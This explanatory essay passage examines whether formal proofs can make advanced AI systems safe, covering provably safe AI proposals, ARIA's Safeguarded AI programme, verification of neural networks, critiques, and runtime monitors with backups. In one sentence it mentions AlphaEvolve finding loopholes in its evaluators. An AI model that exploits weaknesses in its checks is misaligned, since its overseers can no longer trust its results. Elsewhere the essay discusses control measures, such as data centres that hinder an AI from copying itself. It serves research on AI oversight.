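Reviewers can also test a definition by proving simple facts about it. In the example where danger begins at 0.33, they could ask for a proof that x = 0.33 counts as unsafe. If someone had typed 0.34, no such proof would exist. They could also ask for a state that satisfies all the starting conditions, which would expose the impossible condition in the barrier example. These tests catch only the mistakes someone thought to look for. They are also much easier to devise for a distance from a wall than for a broad claim about how an AI system will behave.

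## Can proofs of this kind be given for advanced AI systems?

Nobody can yet prove that an advanced AI system, such as a large language model, will cause no serious harm, mainly because nobody has a formal definition of serious harm or a mathematical model of the world that predicts the effects of a system's answers. Rounding error is a minor reason. Researchers can prove narrower claims about small networks, about how an output responds to small changes in the input, and about the ordinary software around a model.

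### The proposal

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only way to control AI systems more capable than people. However clever a system is, it can't do what is provably impossible, and a simple checker can test a proof even if an untrusted AI found it. Their examples include DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

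*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a general framework with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can be a proof for all inputs or a limit on the probability of harm.

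The barrier certificates described earlier fit this pattern. The equation ẋ = f(x) is the world model, the set of unsafe states gives the specification, and the solver and checker together are the verifier.

Komendantskaya gives an example in which one car follows another and a neural network controls how hard the rear car brakes. The world model consists of the equations of motion and assumes that the front car keeps a constant speed. The specification is that the gap p stays above zero. If the rear car closes on the front car at speed v and brakes at a rate of at least B, the gap shrinks by at most v²/(2B), which is 10 metres when v is 10 metres per second and B is 5 metres per second squared.

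The proof has three steps. First, a verifier shows that the network brakes at B or harder whenever p > v²/(2B). Second, since the network works with numbers scaled to between −1 and 1, another proof converts this result into metres and seconds. Third, the equations of motion show that the cars never collide. Only the first step concerns the network, and existing verifiers can handle that step if the network is small.

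### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, known as davidad, and will finish at the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proposals.

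ARIA has since changed the plan twice. In November 2025 it cancelled the machine-learning part, which would have given £18 million to a new organisation. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary commercial models were likely to gain the necessary abilities anyway. The money went into software tools for writing and checking proofs.

The second change concerned applications. The University of Oxford announced in 2025 that nine teams had received funding to work on safety guarantees for AI in critical settings. ARIA let them finish but cancelled the next round and turned to cybersecurity. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the new programme director, Nora Ammann, says one reason is that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI.

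The programme has so far delivered mostly groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and certificates. One applications team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight new projects with £22 million in funding will test whether AI can help prove the security of real software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices. The programme has yet to announce an advanced AI system running under the kind of guarantee Dalrymple and colleagues describe.

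### What researchers have proved about neural networks

We can infer little about the strength of a proof from the size of the network unless we also know what the proof shows. The table compares some of the main results.

| System | Approximate size | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance network (ACAS Xu) | 300 ReLU units | Rules about advice for whole ranges of situations |
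| Transformers that find the largest number in a list | One layer | Minimum accuracy over all possible lists |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | Same label after small changes to particular images |
| Classifiers with Lipschitz bounds | Up to billions of parameters | Same label after small changes to particular inputs |

VNN-COMP, the yearly verifier competition, included VGG-16, and verifiers proved some of the claims about how it responds to changes in its input. These changes ranged from altering a single pixel to slightly altering all 150,528 input values. The billion-parameter figure comes from Murray, who cites recent work on Lipschitz certification. Lipschitz certification scales well because the slow calculation happens only once per network, but it is useful only for networks trained with it in mind. The standard attention step in language models has no finite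 Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a different kind of claim, about the accuracy of small transformers, the type of network behind language models. They trained the transformers to find the largest number in a short list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, a brute-force proof has to test all 64⁴, or about 17 million, lists. They looked for shorter proofs based on how the network works. If the network pays most attention to the largest number and then copies it, a proof can bound the influence of the other numbers without testing every combination.

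*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* tested 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, but proofs based on a more accurate understanding of the network gave stronger ones. The main obstacle was the part of the network's behaviour that had no recognisable pattern. Suppose 100 leftover terms can each change a score by up to 0.01. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for 1. Over several layers, these allowances can grow until the bound is useless, even in exact arithmetic.

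*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to networks that had learned to combine permutations of five objects. The proof took about a third as long as brute force and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. This is a long way from a proof about a language model, where brute force isn't feasible even as a comparison, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 pieces.

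Another option is to replace the network with something easier to verify. Tegmark describes an automated method that examined a network trained to add numbers and wrote Python code for the algorithm it had learned. The researchers then proved in the verification language Dafny that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly. The proof applies to the extracted algorithm, so the safest course is to run the algorithm and discard the network. But for most of what a language model does, nobody knows of a short program that could replace the network.

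### Why a stable answer can still be harmful

The largest proofs in the table show that an answer stays the same when the input changes slightly, not that the answer is right. A classifier that labels every image "cat" always passes this test. In Murray's experiments with ideal arithmetic, more than a fifth of the certified answers for the colour photographs were wrong.

The proofs also cover only the neighbourhoods of chosen inputs. A deployed system will receive inputs that are far from all of them.

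For text, it isn't clear what a small change would be. Adding the single word "not" to a request may reverse what the system should do, and a model that then gave the same answer to both versions would be faulty. We could prove that an answer stays the same when synonyms replace some of the words, but such a proof would also hold for a model that gave the same harmful answer every time.

Harm also depends on what happens after the system answers, because the same paragraph of chemistry can help a student or a poisoner. An AI agent may also cause harm through a series of steps that are each harmless on their own. To rule out harm, a proof would have to cover every input, follow the consequences of the outputs, and include a definition of harm.

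### The missing world model

The most detailed case against the proposal is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*. Dickson mainly objects that proofs are about symbols, and we have no exact symbolic description of the physical world.

One of the essay's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal verification tool to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 to 40 percent.

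Biology is harder. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulator would need accurate starting data, and mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data for researchers at Google. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds describes one proposal of this kind as requiring a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

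Omohundro replied in the discussion of Dickson's essay that physicists already have a complete formal account of the laws behind everyday events, and that engineers have built reliable models on it. But knowing the laws doesn't make it possible to calculate their consequences. Another participant, who agrees with Omohundro about the laws, notes that supercomputers can't yet simulate even an oxygen nucleus from them. Engineers use approximations and measurements instead, so their models hold only under conditions that someone has tested.

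A better reply is that a world model can be crude if it is conservative. Dalrymple and colleagues don't require a complete model, only one that covers every effect relevant to the specification. For the two cars, a proof that allows any braking rate above 4 metres per second squared doesn't need a theory of tyres, but it requires a larger gap, 12.5 metres instead of 10.

Proofs of this kind work when we can put limits on what might happen, as engineers often can for vehicles, power grids and medical pumps, but they don't help much with a chatbot. A cautious model of how people might use an answer would have to include almost anything people can do, so almost every answer would count as unsafe.

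AI might also learn the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse, and points to methods that measure the error between the two. But *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe. A model that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong in rare situations. An agent that searches the model for the best plan may favour plans that exploit those errors, much as AlphaEvolve found loopholes in its evaluators.

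### Specifying harm

Even with a perfect world model, we would still have to specify which outcomes to forbid. Dickson's example is misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context. A rule against false statements wouldn't cover that case, and a rule against misleading statements would need a formal theory of what readers believe.

A participant in the same discussion describes a similar problem that involves only software. Programmers can prove that their program has no buffer overflows, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. But a series of normal requests from the program could still trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. To rule that out, the proof would need a description of every system the program might contact, including bugs nobody has found. The programmers could instead prove that the program never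 affects anything outside itself, but such a program would be useless.

Translating ordinary language into formal rules is also unreliable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations are usually well-formed but often don't mean what the author intended.

The title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) also suggests a theoretical limit, and a limit of this kind follows from Alan Turing's work. For any program P that only calculates, we can build a system that runs P and then does something harmful if P ever finishes. This system is safe exactly when P runs forever. If some rulebook could certify every safe system and no unsafe ones, we could run P and search for a certificate at the same time. Eventually either P would finish or the search would find a certificate, so we would learn whether P ever finishes. Turing proved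 that no general method can determine this for every program.

Omohundro replies that we needn't verify arbitrary programs, because we can design systems so that their safety is provable. This is a good answer to Turing's argument, since a programmer who limits a loop to 100 rounds knows that it stops without solving the halting problem. Similarly, Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, but so is verifying small ReLU networks, which tools often manage in practice. Omohundro's answer is weaker for today's leading AI systems, because their weights come from training and nobody designed them to be easy to verify.

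NIST (2026), the US standards agency, says that a proof in the style of Kurt Gödel supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. Monitoring would be necessary even without the theorem, because we can't tell from a proof when the world has stopped matching the model used in the proof.

### Proving narrower properties

Some of Dickson's critics say that the essay attacks a more ambitious claim than Tegmark and Omohundro made. Proving that a DNA synthesiser will never produce a sequence on a fixed list is an ordinary software problem, even though proving that it will never produce anything harmful is hopeless. Because the list replaces a definition of harm, the proof needs no model of the human body.

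That proof would be useful, but it doesn't cover dangerous sequences that nobody has listed, and it applies only to the machine it describes. Dickson asks how a buyer would know that the machine they have has the same circuits and software, with no hidden changes. A person using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the system. Ammann accepts that this is an unsolved problem and suggests that cryptography and supply-chain security may help. Dickson expects that physical inspections will also be necessary, and AI companies may not agree to them.

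### Verifying the software around the model

A guarantee doesn't always require a proof about the neural network. Ammann describes systems in which a monitor checks the main controller and switches to a simple backup when necessary. The main controller can then be a network of any size, as long as the proof covers the monitor and the backup.

In the two-car example, suppose the monitor checks the gap every 0.1 seconds, the cars are closing at 10 metres per second, and the network can increase that speed by at most 3 metres per second each second. Before the next check, the gap can shrink by 1.015 metres and the closing speed can reach 10.3 metres per second. Braking at 5 metres per second squared then takes another 10.609 metres. If the monitor takes over whenever the gap is less than about 11.63 metres, the cars can't collide under the model's assumptions, whatever the network does.

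This approach needs a danger that the monitor can measure and a backup action that is always safe, and language-model agents often have neither. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that runtime monitoring is the most mature method for these agents and the only one in demonstrated commercial use, but its guarantees cover only one or a few steps. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task. An agent that stops halfway through a transfer may leave the accounts in a worse state than if it had never started.

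Proofs can also protect the computers that AI runs on. In an earlier US military research programme, expert testers mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. Verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), withstood these attacks. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes data centres that use formally verified protocols to keep attackers from stealing AI models. Such protections could also make it harder for an AI system to copy itself or obtain more computing power, which is one of Omohundro's aims.

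Verified software does not make the model trustworthy. If the model produces a harmful answer, a secure data centre will still deliver it to an authorised user. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* says that a proof gives assurance "between the implementation and the spec", but not between the specification and the world. Hatfield-Dodds supports using verified software too, but says it is no substitute for other work on AI safety.

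### Letting AI write the proofs

Dickson predicted that AI would do little to overcome these obstacles before superintelligence, but allowed for progress in theorem proving, where the advances have been large. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. That averages almost 1.5 million lines per library, far more than human experts could practically write. High cost was one of the main reasons so little software had been verified, and that barrier is disappearing.

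There is much less evidence for modelling and specification. Compiled code is a favourable case because processor instructions have precise definitions and many security properties are easy to state formally. The libraries' proofs didn't need a model of human behaviour. AI may help write such models, but a proof checker can't verify that they are accurate.

As proofs get easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend more on specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to review. Safeguarded AI is therefore also funding tools that look for hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Ammann leaves open how much help AI can safely give, since that depends on how reliable those systems are.

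### Where numerical error ranks

Two obstacles come before numerical error in proving a broad claim such as "this language model will not cause a catastrophe". The first is that we lack the specification and world model needed to state the claim formally. The second is finding any proof for a network of that size.

Even in the two-car example, the assumptions matter far more than the rounding. If rounding reduced the braking rate from 5 to 4.99999 metres per second squared, the necessary gap would grow from 10 metres to 10.00002. If a wet road reduced the rate to 4, the necessary gap would be 12.5 metres. If the front car also braked at 5, which the model rules out, the rear car would keep closing at 10 metres per second and would cover an 11-metre gap in 1.1 seconds.

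Numerical error becomes the main obstacle when the other problems are largely solved. This is most likely for small controllers in aircraft, vehicles and power equipment, where engineers have good equations and can state the danger as a distance, voltage or temperature. The certificates that Ammann wants the programme's tools to support include barrier functions and branch-and-bound proofs. Rounding can determine whether these proofs hold if the margin is small or an untrusted supplier provides the network.

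The network's own rounding could become the main obstacle to proving even narrow claims about large models. Murray's method for including this rounding certified nothing in half precision, even for far smaller networks, and large models commonly run in 16-bit or smaller formats. Hardware that adds the products in single precision would reduce the error, but certification would require knowing exactly where each rounding takes place.
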